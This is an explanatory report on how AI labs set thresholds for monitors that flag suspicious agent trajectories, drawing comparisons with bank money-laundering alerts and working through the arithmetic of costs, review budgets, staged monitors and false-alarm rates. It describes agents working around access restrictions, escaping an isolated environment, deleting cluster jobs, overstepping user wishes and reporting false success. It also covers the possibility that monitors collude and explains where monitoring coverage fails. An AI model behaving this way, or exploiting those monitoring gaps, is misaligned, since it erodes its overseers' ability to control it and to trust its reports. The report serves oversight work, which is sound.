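# Setting escalation thresholds for monitors that flag suspicious AI agent behavior

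## Monitors, scores and thresholds in AI labs and in banks

An escalation threshold is the score at which an automated monitor hands a case to a person. AI companies need one because their AI agents carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision and produce far more work than people can read. A trajectory is the full record of what an agent read, wrote and did on one task. A monitor gives each trajectory a suspicion score, and a trajectory that scores at or above the threshold becomes an alert. Escalating an alert means passing it to a person, or to a more senior reviewer, for a decision. The review budget is the number of cases that people can properly examine in a given period.

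Raising the threshold keeps harmless cases from overwhelming reviewers but lets more harmful cases through unread. Banks have faced this trade-off for two decades in the systems that search customers' transactions for signs of money laundering.

### A trajectory in an AI lab

Labs mostly monitor their own agents offline, after the agents have acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the usual process, in which an AI monitor reads transcripts of agents' actions and flags suspicious ones. Human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

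OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026. The monitor, which ran on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, reviewed each full conversation after the session ended, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It then assigned a category and a severity level, which served as a score, and people saw only the conversations that looked problematic. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) recounts a case in which an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before settling on an approach that respected the restriction. Investigators found that the behavior was partly caused by the wording of OpenAI's own instructions to the agent, which had encouraged it. New wording made such incidents rarer but did not end them. Whether a case like this counts as harmful is a matter of judgment,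 though the calculations later in this report treat it as a yes or no.

By March OpenAI had run the system for five months on tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, reserved for rare and serious misbehavior such as coherent scheming (the sustained pursuit of a hidden goal). About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level and went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. Many of those were tests in which staff had deliberately provoked the agents. The moderate alerts averaged roughly 200 a month and made up at most one conversation in 10,000, even if "tens of millions" meant only ten million.

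OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure with confidence how much the monitor missed on open-ended real traffic. It did say that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but GovAI points out that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases.

A monitor also cannot raise an alert on work that never reaches it. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its coverage, mostly from bespoke or local setups. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside exercise that examined the system as it stood on July 21, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), the exercise put coverage lower, at roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic. The two figures may be shares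 of different totals, since OpenAI's concerned coding agents in particular.

OpenAI was already expanding the system during that exercise. webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026) reports that by late October it covered all internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, along with every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The single monitor had also become a series of steps. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them in order as probes that read a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Each step that can drop a case has its own threshold, explicit or implicit.

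In the March version, the monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. IT Brief UK does not report how long people then took to decide. In September 2026, a model reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began work three minutes later. Because that incident was serious, it is weak evidence of how long an ordinary moderate alert waits for a response.

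A trusted monitor is a model or classifier that scores an agent's behavior and is believed not to be working against its operators. A company that monitors its models with other models of its own needs some evidence for that belief. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether Claude models acting as graders and monitors might cover for one another. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches and other methods that do not depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no warning signs of deliberate tampering. This makes collusion less likely, though tens of hours of reading can cover only a small fraction of the traffic.

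A monitor and its threshold are usually part of a control protocol, a fixed procedure for using an AI that may be untrustworthy. The protocol combines monitoring, review and limits on the AI's actions. The limits matter because offline review happens after the AI has acted, so it can lead people to reverse the damage and prevent a repeat but cannot stop the original action.

### A customer in a bank

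The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks to monitor their customers. The FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), part of a manual for bank examiners, names the two main reports banks file to comply with the act. One is the currency transaction report, which covers cash transactions above $10,000. The other is the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank must file with the government when it suspects financial crime.

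Suppose a customer deposits $9,500 in cash on four days within two weeks. The bank's software flags the account under a rule for repeated cash deposits just under $10,000. (For less familiar patterns, a bank may use a statistical score with a threshold, much as a lab does.) An investigator then looks at the account's history and what the bank knows about the customer. If the customer owns a restaurant whose takings have been at that level for years, the investigator closes the alert. If the customer seems to have split up a larger sum to avoid the currency report, a practice bankers call structuring, the bank files a SAR.

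A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions involve something unlawful, such as an attempt to evade the currency report. Amounts near the $10,000 line are not enough on their own to require filing. Regulators issued guidance on this standard in October 2025, and Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) and NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explain it.

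*Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, published by the FFIEC, a council of US banking agencies, divides this process into five parts. A bank identifies unusual activity, manages the resulting alerts, decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), completes and files the report, and keeps monitoring in case the activity continues. Besides software, alerts can come from employees and law enforcement inquiries. The parts depend on one another, so a failure in one can undermine the others. For example, U.S. Bank capped its alerts, and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, imposed a $185 million penalty.

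Banks are a useful comparison for AI labs because launderers are rare among a bank's customers, each review takes a trained person's time, and launderers change their habits once they learn what raises an alert, as agents may come to do.

The comparison with banks has limits, and one affects every number that banks publish about their alerts. A suspicious activity report (SAR) records a suspicion, and the bank often never learns whether a crime took place. A bank that counts its SARs as successes is therefore measuring how often its investigators agreed that an alert looked suspicious. A lab, by contrast, has the agent's trajectory and can often establish what the agent did, even when the reason is unclear.

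### Why most alerts about rare harm are false

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that become alerts, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that become alerts. Both depend on the monitor and its threshold. Precision is the share of alerts that are harmful cases. It also depends on the base rate, and is lower when harm is rare.

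Take an invented month in which a company's agents produce 1,000,000 trajectories, 10 of them harmful, and its staff can review 500. The base rate is 1 in 100,000. Write N for the number of trajectories, H for the number of harmful ones, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Then:

alerts = dH + f(N − H)

precision = dH / (dH + f(N − H))

Two settings of the threshold give these results:

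| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Harmful cases among the alerts | 8 | 5 |
| Harmless cases among the alerts | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Total alerts | about 10,008 | about 505 |
| Precision | 0.08% | 1% |
| Harmful cases that raise no alert | 2 | 5 |

Most alerts are false because the 1% false-positive rate applies to 999,990 harmless trajectories, while the 80% detection rate applies to only ten harmful ones. Better detection would barely change this, since a monitor that caught all ten at the same false-positive rate would produce only 10 real alerts in about 10,010.

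Before any monitoring, the odds that a trajectory is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. An alert multiplies those odds by d/f, which raises them to 1 to 1,250 at the lower threshold (d/f = 80) and 1 to 100 at the higher one (d/f = 1,000). For half of all alerts to be real, d/f would have to reach 100,000. A monitor with 50% detection could then raise only about five false alarms in a million trajectories.

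Once reviews are limited to 500, the higher threshold looks better. Staff can open almost every alert at that setting and can expect to find nearly five harmful cases in the month. At the lower threshold, they can open only about one alert in twenty, and if they pick at random, they can expect to find 0.4 harmful cases. They could instead start with the highest scores, but that amounts to raising the threshold.

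The false-positive rate is easier to estimate than the detection rate. Almost all traffic is harmless, so the share of traffic that a monitor flags is close to its false-positive rate. Anthropic reports that the current versions of its two offline monitors flag 1.2% and 1% of the internal traffic they process. Estimating the detection rate requires cases already known to be harmful, which have to come from planted examples or from samples of the cases that raised no alert. The estimate then depends on the examples used. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged 96% of the conversations in one test set but 72% of the synthetic reasoning passages in another, though the first figure counts whole conversations and the second counts single passages.

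Most labs would not send 1% of their traffic to people. At Anthropic, a second stage drops 95% of the flags from the monitor with the 1% rate, which leaves 0.05% of the traffic, the same rate as in the right-hand column of the table. Software then summarizes what remains, and researchers read on the order of 50 trajectories a week. The second stage can also drop real incidents. Twice, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, and the first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on more dangerous kinds of behavior. In the invented month, a second stage that removed 95% of the false alarms and three of the eight real alarms would turn the left-hand column into the right-hand one. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of test attacks that reach human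 review, because the share that the first monitor flags can overstate how well the whole system works.

Gaps in coverage lower the detection rate further. If harm is as common in unmonitored work as in monitored work, the overall detection rate is the share of work covered multiplied by the share of harmful trajectories the monitor detects when it sees them. With 75% coverage and 80% detection, the monitor catches 60% of harmful trajectories, or six of the ten. Anthropic argues that its own gaps probably act like a fixed reduction of this kind. The estimate is too high if harmful work is concentrated where no monitor is running. A monitor that checks only a sample of exchanges can still see part of most long trajectories. Anthropic ran one monitor on a quarter of the exchanges in which its most common agent setups took actions. If each exchange is sampled independently, an agent that takes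 ten actions has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of having at least one in the sample. The company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

A 2026 search by Anthropic shows the same arithmetic in real data. After finding incidents in which models had unexpected internet access, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of it, such as web addresses. The first stage was deliberately broad and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed all of these in the second stage and found the four incidents that the company already knew about. The first stage's precision was therefore tiny, though not exactly four in 9.2 million, because one incident can span several transcripts. At 500 reviews a month, people would have needed about 1,500 years to read the flagged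 transcripts.

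## Choosing a threshold from costs or from review capacity

Nobody can read millions of flagged transcripts, so an operator has to decide when to stop. Under the cost rule, people keep reviewing until the next review would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. Under the capacity rule, the operator limits false alarms to the number staff can handle and catches as much harm as possible within that limit.

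### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a trajectory is harmful given its score, and L the loss that the operator averts by catching it. Let r be the reviewer's catch rate, the chance that someone who opens a harmful case recognizes it, and let c be the cost of one review. If nobody opens the trajectory, the expected loss is pL. If somebody does, the operator pays c and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses the harm, for an expected total of c + p(1 − r)L. A review is therefore worth its cost when

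p × r × L > c

The threshold is the probability at which the cost of a review equals the loss it is expected to prevent, which is c/(rL). With a review cost (c) of $50, a catch rate (r) of 80% and a loss (L) of $1 million, the threshold is 0.00625%, or 1 in 16,000. That is only about six times the base rate in the invented month, so even weak grounds for suspicion would justify a review.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a version of this rule for a language model that must either act on its own answer or ask a person. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as asking, the model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. This version assumes the person is always right (r = 1).

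The number of cases the rule selects depends heavily on how common harm is. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a guard on 125 hand-labeled agent actions and set the cost of letting through the most dangerous ones at 50 times the cost of a false alarm. The lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything, as expected when 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. In the invented month, where harm is rare, the same ratio selects far fewer cases. A loss worth 50 reviews, or $2,500, puts the threshold at a 2.5% chance of harm. The 505 top-scoring trajectories include only five harmful ones, so at most about 200 could reach that threshold (200 × 2.5% = 5). Staff would leave more than half of their 500 reviews unused.

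The rule also treats r as fixed. Turan simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 cases and less so with each one after that. When the guard escalated 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it escalated everything. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people. But if real reviewers tire in a similar way, each extra case makes them worse at all the others, and c should account for that decline.

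### The capacity rule

Many operators cannot credibly estimate L. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) points out the same difficulty in medical screening, where nobody has a good price for the pain and anxiety that a wrong result causes. The Neyman–Pearson approach does not require such an estimate. The operator chooses the highest acceptable false-positive rate and then maximizes the detection rate within that limit.

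An operator can choose which cases to escalate by dividing the scores into narrow bands and calculating each band's likelihood ratio, which is its share of all harmful cases divided by its share of all harmless cases. This ratio is the detection gained per unit of false-positive rate added. To maximize detection, the operator starts with the band that has the highest ratio and works down until the false-positive rate reaches its limit. Any other selection with the same false-positive rate would include some lower-ratio cases in place of higher-ratio ones, and swapping them would raise detection. If higher scores always have higher ratios, the best selection is every case above a threshold.

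Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this result to guards that can block an agent's actions. No rule that uses the same information can do better, however elaborate, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms without more misses needs a monitor with better information. The result assumes that the guard's decisions do not affect what the agent tries next. If a block changes what the agent does next, scores recorded from unblocked runs may not show how a given threshold will perform.

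In the hypothetical month, a capacity of 500 reviews for 1,000,000 trajectories limits the false-positive rate to about 0.05%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a percentage does not define an operating policy without the expected number of cases for human review.

A lab should also compare monitors at the flag rate its review capacity allows. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared ways to detect agents that report success on tasks they have failed. When each method could flag 10% of trajectories, a small statistical classifier found 72% of the false successes and the strongest language-model judge found 13%. A lab that can review only 0.05% of its traffic would have to repeat the comparison at that rate, because the ranking might differ.

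### What a review budget implies about the value of averting harm

*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, treats the two approaches as separate paradigms. The first minimizes a weighted sum of both kinds of error, and the second limits one kind while minimizing the other. The two are still closely related. The likelihood ratio multiplies the base-rate odds, as d/f did earlier, so a cutoff on p is also a cutoff on the ratio. If every harmful case would cause the same loss, both rules rank cases identically and differ only in where they stop. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this connection to solve the capacity problem through the cost problem.

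An operator who sets a threshold from capacity has therefore also put a price on harm. Suppose that the last case staff reach in the invented month has a 0.5% chance of being harmful. (The average among the 505 alerts is 1%, but the last case is weaker than the average.) If that review is only just worth doing, then

L = c / (p × r) = $50 / (0.005 × 0.8) = $12,500

By stopping there, the operator acts as if preventing one harmful trajectory were worth $12,500. Doctors use the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would choose a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

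Banks also accept some missed cases in exchange for fewer false alarms, usually without putting a price on a missed case. SAS, which sells monitoring software, gives an example in *3 techniques to improve AML transaction monitoring strategies*. When thresholds are low enough to catch every productive alert, only 41% of alerts are productive. Raising the thresholds lifts that share to 75% but loses one productive alert. SAS advises having an investigator examine the lost alert before the bank accepts the change.

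If the true loss is $1 million, the last review has an expected benefit of $4,000 and costs $50. This is evidence that the budget is too small. With only 500 reviews, the top 500 cases are still the best ones for staff to read.

The two thresholds in the earlier table show roughly how far the review budget should grow. Moving from the higher to the lower one adds about 9,500 reviews a month, which cost $475,000. Reviewers then see three more harmful trajectories and catch 2.4 of them on average. The extra reviews are worth the cost if L is above about $198,000. Reading the remaining 990,000 trajectories would cost $49.5 million and catch 1.6 more, which is worth the cost only if L exceeds about $31 million. If L is $1 million, the company should pay for the 9,500 extra reviews but should not read everything.

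If the operator cannot hire that many reviewers, it could reduce the time each review takes, improve the monitor so that the top 500 contain more of the harm, or reduce the amount of risky work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that maximum, the operator should slow the agents down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

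The $12,500 figure depends on its inputs, and r, the reviewer's catch rate, may be the least reliable of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, approving an agent's commands as they worked, stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. A dedicated reviewer should do better than someone interrupted mid-task. But if r were 13.6%, the same stopping point would imply a value of about $73,500, and the 500 reviews would catch fewer than one harmful trajectory a month.

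### A fixed threshold or the top 500 each month

An operator with a budget of 500 reviews a month can either fix the threshold at the score that about 500 trajectories exceed in a typical month, or review the 500 highest-scoring trajectories each month, whatever their scores. The two rules give almost the same results in a typical month but differ when conditions change.

| | Typical month | Traffic doubles | Risk doubles |
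|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful trajectories | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Alerts at the fixed threshold | about 505 | about 1,010 | about 510 |
| Harmful cases among those alerts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful cases among the top 500 | about 5 | about 5 to 10 | about 10 |

When traffic doubles, a fixed threshold keeps the detection rate at 50% but doubles the work, so a backlog forms unless more reviewers are added. Under the top-500 rule, the work stays constant but the detection rate falls, possibly to 25%, depending on how well the monitor ranks the highest-scoring cases. Reviewers can't tell from their queue that this has happened. The last case they open is now more suspicious than before, which implies a lower value for averting harm, even though no one decided that harm matters less.

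When risk doubles, the two methods behave almost identically, and neither responds as the cost rule requires. The odds of harm roughly double at every score, so the operator should review cases that were not worth reviewing before. But the number of alerts barely rises, from 505 to 510, which is well within ordinary monthly variation. The operator can learn of the change only from what reviewers find, and even there, confirmed cases rise only from about four to about eight.

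A large failure is easier to notice with a fixed threshold. If a faulty update made 1,000 trajectories harmful in one month, alerts would jump to about 1,000. Under the top-500 rule, staff would still open 500 cases. They would find far more harm than usual, but they could not tell from the size of the queue how much harm they had left unread.

An operator also cannot know the top 500 until the month is over. For prompt reviews, the operator can take the top 16 or 17 trajectories each day, or regularly reset a threshold from recent scores. A sensible compromise is to keep the threshold fixed for a set period, count every alert above it, and separately record how many the staff could not open. Banks have the same duty to report suspicious activity however busy their investigators are. SAS describes setting thresholds from available workload, or from a fixed percentage of the most active customers,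 as a simplistic method that regulators do not favor.

### Clear, review or block

If a monitor works before an action takes effect, the operator has a third option, which is to block the action automatically. Let B be the cost of blocking a harmless action. The expected costs are then:

clear: pL

review: c + p(1 − r)L

block: (1 − p)B

Review becomes cheaper than clearing when p exceeds c/(rL), as before, and blocking becomes cheaper than review when p exceeds (B − c) / (B + (1 − r)L). Suppose B is $500 and the other figures are unchanged. If L is $12,500, people should review cases with p between 0.5% and 15%, and software should block anything above that. If L is $1 million, the review band runs from 0.00625% to about 0.22%. Software would then block all of the top 500 trajectories in the invented month, although at least 98% of them are harmless. The blocking threshold is this low partly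 because the reviewer misses a fifth of the harm. With a perfect reviewer, it would be 90%.

A monitor doesn't need a review band if a mistaken block causes less trouble than a review. The auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes close to this case. In auto mode, a classifier replaces most requests for the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent receives a reason with each block and usually finds another way to do the task. A false alarm therefore leads to little more than a retry. The system escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

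Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study two thresholds under a fixed review budget. A classifier gives each case a probability. Software rejects cases below the lower threshold and accepts those above the upper one, and people decide the rest. For each budget, the framework finds the pair of thresholds that gives the best performance. The choice of objective matters, because the formal one in the paper counts only true positives. Software could maximize it by accepting nearly everything without review. The accuracy and F1 objectives that they also discuss do not have this flaw. (F1 is a measure that combines precision and the detection rate.)

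In their simulations of 10,000 cases each, reviewing 20% of cases allowed an F1 score of about 0.93 when the scores were split evenly between high and low. On a real system for matching duplicate records, the framework's estimated F1 was above 0.985 with less than 3% reviewed. No correct answers were available for those records, so the estimate assumes that the system's probabilities were accurate.

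When the goal is accuracy, the framework sends reviewers the cases closest to p = 0.5. Without a review, software would choose the likelier answer and be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. That probability is highest at p = 0.5, so a perfect reviewer improves accuracy most there.

This works for duplicate records, where the two kinds of mistake cost about the same, but not for rare, severe harm. Software that cleared every trajectory in the invented month would be 99.999% accurate and catch nothing. Few if any trajectories would come near 0.5, and a case with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss would go unreviewed. When the costs differ, a perfect reviewer adds the most at p = B/(B + L), where clearing and blocking have the same expected cost. With B at $500 and L at $1 million, that point is about 0.05%, a thousand times lower than 50%. Muric and Minton note that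 their framework could include unequal costs, but they do not work out that version.

A lab may also want people involved in cases with the highest monitor scores, where there is little doubt that harm occurred. They would still need to find out why it happened and decide what to do next.

### A cheap monitor that feeds a costlier one

The same logic applies when a more expensive model does the second review. Claude Code's auto mode runs a fast filter over actions that simple rules have not already allowed, and sends only the flagged ones to a slower check that reasons about them. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls and 52 real agent actions that overstepped what the user wanted.

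| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overstepping actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The slower check removed about 95% of the false alarms and more than doubled the misses. The ratio d/f from the previous section rose from about 11 to about 200. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate of the full system could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The second stage cannot recover anything the first stage dropped, so the first stage should have a low threshold.

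*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, built at Anthropic to detect dangerous conversations with users. A small model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a model roughly three times as expensive. The system cost 5.4 times less to run than an earlier single classifier. Much of that saving came from improvements other than the two-stage design, since the updated second-stage model alone was three times cheaper than the earlier classifier. The small model accounted for about 77% of the new system's cost because it ran on all the traffic, so making the first stage cheaper would save more than sending fewer cases to the second.

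In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes of a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their system uses the probe's result when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the cases in between to a language model. One such combination made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

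Kramár and colleagues set the probe's own threshold by giving the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates, and harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones, one miss can still count for far more than one false alarm. At the base rate of the invented month, it would count as much as about 10,000 false alarms. An operator who borrows weights from another system should first convert them into weights per case.

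Choosing which cases to send for more expensive review is a separate problem. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sends the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, because the scores are not reliable as probabilities. That can work on test sets where half the cases are harmful, but in the invented month the median trajectory ranks 500,000th for suspicion and is almost certainly harmless.

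*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second probe to predict how much the more expensive model would improve the answer. With a budget of 35% of cases, this raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over escalating the most uncertain cases. The paper also compares fixed quotas with a calibrated threshold. When the more expensive model was the weaker one and the budget was 80% of cases, the quota used the whole budget, while the threshold escalated only about 35% of cases and gave more accurate results.

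The same is true of human review, because r can vary from case to case. A trajectory with a 2% chance of harm but a record too sparse to judge (r = 0.1) deserves half as much attention as one with a 0.5% chance of harm and a clear record (r = 0.8).

### Irreversible acts, unreliable probabilities and levels of severity

In the cost rule, L is the loss that a review averts, which can be much smaller than the damage an agent does. If an agent destroys the only copy of a dataset, offline review comes too late and lowering the review threshold does not help, so the check has to happen before the action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and reserves human review for irreversible or high-impact ones.

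When a review can still prevent the damage, the operator should rank cases by expected loss, p × L, not by p alone. A review is worth $1,600 for a 0.1% chance of an irreversible $2 million loss but only $80 for a 20% chance of a $500 loss, yet a monitor that scores only the probability of harm would rank the $500 case first. Expected loss may still understate the danger of the $2 million case, since a company should give extra weight to a loss it could not survive.

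Many small harms create the opposite problem. Suppose 1,000 trajectories each have a 5% chance of causing $100 of damage. Each review is worth $4, so under the rule nobody opens any of the trajectories, and the company loses $5,000 on average. If the trajectories share a cause, such as one badly worded instruction, a single investigation could prevent most of that loss. The rule fails because it treats the cases as unrelated, and grouping them into one alert would fix this.

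Scores that are not true probabilities cause more trouble for the cost rule than for the capacity rule, which only needs scores that rank cases correctly. Suppose half of a monitor's training examples are harmful, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that training set. In that set, a score of 99.8% means the odds of harm are about 500 to 1. In the invented month, where the odds start at 1 in 100,000, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.5%. An operator who treated 99.8% as the real probability would overestimate the benefit of a review 200-fold.

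An operator also cannot simply ask a model how sure it is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' confidence in their own answers from how often the models chose to escalate. Average confidence ranged from 76% to 97%, while accuracy was between 75% and 80%. One model's average confidence was close to its accuracy only because it was far too confident on some tasks and far too cautious on others.

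The remedy is to compare scores with what reviewers find, but this is slow because harm is rare. To estimate a probability of 0.5% to within half its value, staff would need to review about 3,000 cases with scores near the threshold. That would take the entire review budget for six months, and the monitor might change in the meantime. Until then, the implied value of $12,500 is a rough guide that could easily be several times too high or too low.

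Separate thresholds can correct for two different things. In banking, they often correct for differences in normal behavior. SAS gives the example of 15 transactions totaling $100,000 in a month, which might be a lot for an individual but little for a company. If the scores were accurate probabilities for both groups, this kind of correction would be unnecessary. Differences in severity would still call for separate thresholds. Suppose that the budget runs out when a review's expected benefit falls to $4,000:

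| Loss averted | Threshold with unlimited $50 reviews | Threshold when the budget runs out at $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.0625% | 5% |
| $1 million | 0.00625% | 0.5% |
| $10 million | 0.000625% | 0.05% |

Within each column, the last review at every severity level has the same expected benefit. Otherwise, moving a review from one level to another would avert more harm with the same number of reviews. In the bottom row, the threshold with unlimited reviews is below the base rate of 0.001%, so even an average trajectory would be worth reviewing if the harm at stake were that large.

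These thresholds work only if the monitor judges severity correctly, because a grave case that it labels as minor must meet a much higher threshold. For some harms, an operator may prefer a rule that does not depend on a score. For example, auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside service. Anthropic requires users who want to do this to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

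## What counts as one alert, and how to prove a false-alarm rate

In the invented month, 500 reviews for 1,000,000 trajectories allowed a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. That conversion works only if each alert covers one whole trajectory. Many monitors score every action or model call, and a trajectory can contain dozens of these. The alert unit is what the operator counts as one false alarm, whether an action, a trajectory, a task or an agent. Until the operator has chosen a unit, a false-positive rate gives little idea of the reviewers' workload.

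### How false alarms compound over a trajectory

Suppose that a monitor flags each harmless action with probability p, and that a trajectory has n actions. If the flags are independent of one another, a harmless trajectory gets through without any flag with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it raises at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, this comes to 22.6% for five actions, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty.

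Flags are rarely independent, because an agent whose task involves passwords may look suspicious at every step. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits that hold however the flags are related. The rate per trajectory is at least p, which occurs when every action in a flagged trajectory is flagged, and at most np, which occurs when no trajectory has more than one flag. Suppose the trajectories in the invented month have ten actions each and the monitor flags 0.05% of actions. The 5,000 flagged actions could be spread over anywhere from 500 to 5,000 trajectories. The reviewers would have just enough time for 500, but only a tenth of the time they need for 5,000.

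Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how strongly flags cluster in one experiment. An agent held a secret that its operator had told it never to share, and a second agent kept asking for it for up to 20 rounds. A probe of the model's internal activity scored each model call before the call produced any output. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in control runs, where nobody asked for the secret. In new runs where the agent refused throughout, the median number of scored calls was 23. If flags were independent, about 69% of runs of that length would have at least one. The probe actually flagged 30 of the 51 runs (59%), so clustering reduced false alarms a little, but most harmless runs still raised one.

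The choice of unit also changes how good the probe looks:

| Alert unit | Harmful units flagged | Harmless units flagged | Ratio d/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 31 of 38 (82%) | 77 of 1,407 (5.5%) | about 15 |
| Whole run, same threshold | 33 of 38 (87%) | 30 of 51 (59%) | about 1.5 |
| Whole run, stricter threshold | 10 of 38 (26%) | 2 of 51 (4%) | about 7 |

At the original threshold, a flagged call is good evidence that the agent is about to leak the secret, but a flag somewhere in a run is almost no evidence of a leak. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms per run to a tolerable level but loses most of the true detections. Raghav chose it using the test runs themselves, to illustrate the trade-off, so the results probably overstate the probe's performance.

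The right unit depends on what an alert triggers. If each flag sends a single call to a reviewer, the rate per call determines the workload. If a flag halts the agent or leads someone to read the whole trajectory, the operator should count trajectories. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns of failing agent runs, does this by defining its false-alarm rate as the share of successful runs that trigger an alert. A simple way to count trajectories is to score each one by its most suspicious action and set the threshold on those scores. This requires no assumption about how flags cluster within a trajectory.

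### How many harmless cases a certificate needs

A low measured false-alarm rate can be due to luck. A monitor that flags 10% of harmless trajectories will flag none in a random sample of 20 about 12% of the time. To certify a rate, the operator chooses the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α, and an acceptable risk, δ, that the certificate is wrong.

The operator then collects m independent harmless trajectories that played no part in building the monitor, sets the threshold at their highest score and alerts only on scores above it. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless trajectories exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below q, and that requires every one of the m trajectories to have scored below q. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the risk of error is (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping that risk at or below δ requires

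m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), certifying a false-alarm rate of 10% takes 29 harmless cases, and certifying a rate of 5% takes 59. Certifying the 0.05% rate from the invented month takes 5,990. For a small rate α, the number of cases needed is about 3/α, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

These are minimums, and an operator who stops there gets a stricter threshold than the budget requires. With more cases, the operator can lower the threshold until a few of them would raise alarms and still certify the same rate:

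| Independent harmless cases | False alarms allowed among them | Expected false alarms per month |
|---|---|---|
| 5,990 | 0 | about 170 |
| 18,300 | 4 | about 270 |
| 100,000 | 38 | about 390 |

With the minimum sample, about two-thirds of the 500 reviews would go unused in an average month. With a sample of 100,000, most of those would be used.

A lab can easily find that many harmless trajectories, since 5,990 drawn at random would include a harmful one only about 6% of the time. A harmful one included by mistake with a high score would raise the threshold, which would reduce detection but not add false alarms. Independent trajectories are harder to get. If 6,000 trajectories come from 50 recurring tasks, they may provide little more evidence than 50 independent ones. The certificate also doesn't show how much harm the threshold misses, which needs a separate estimate.

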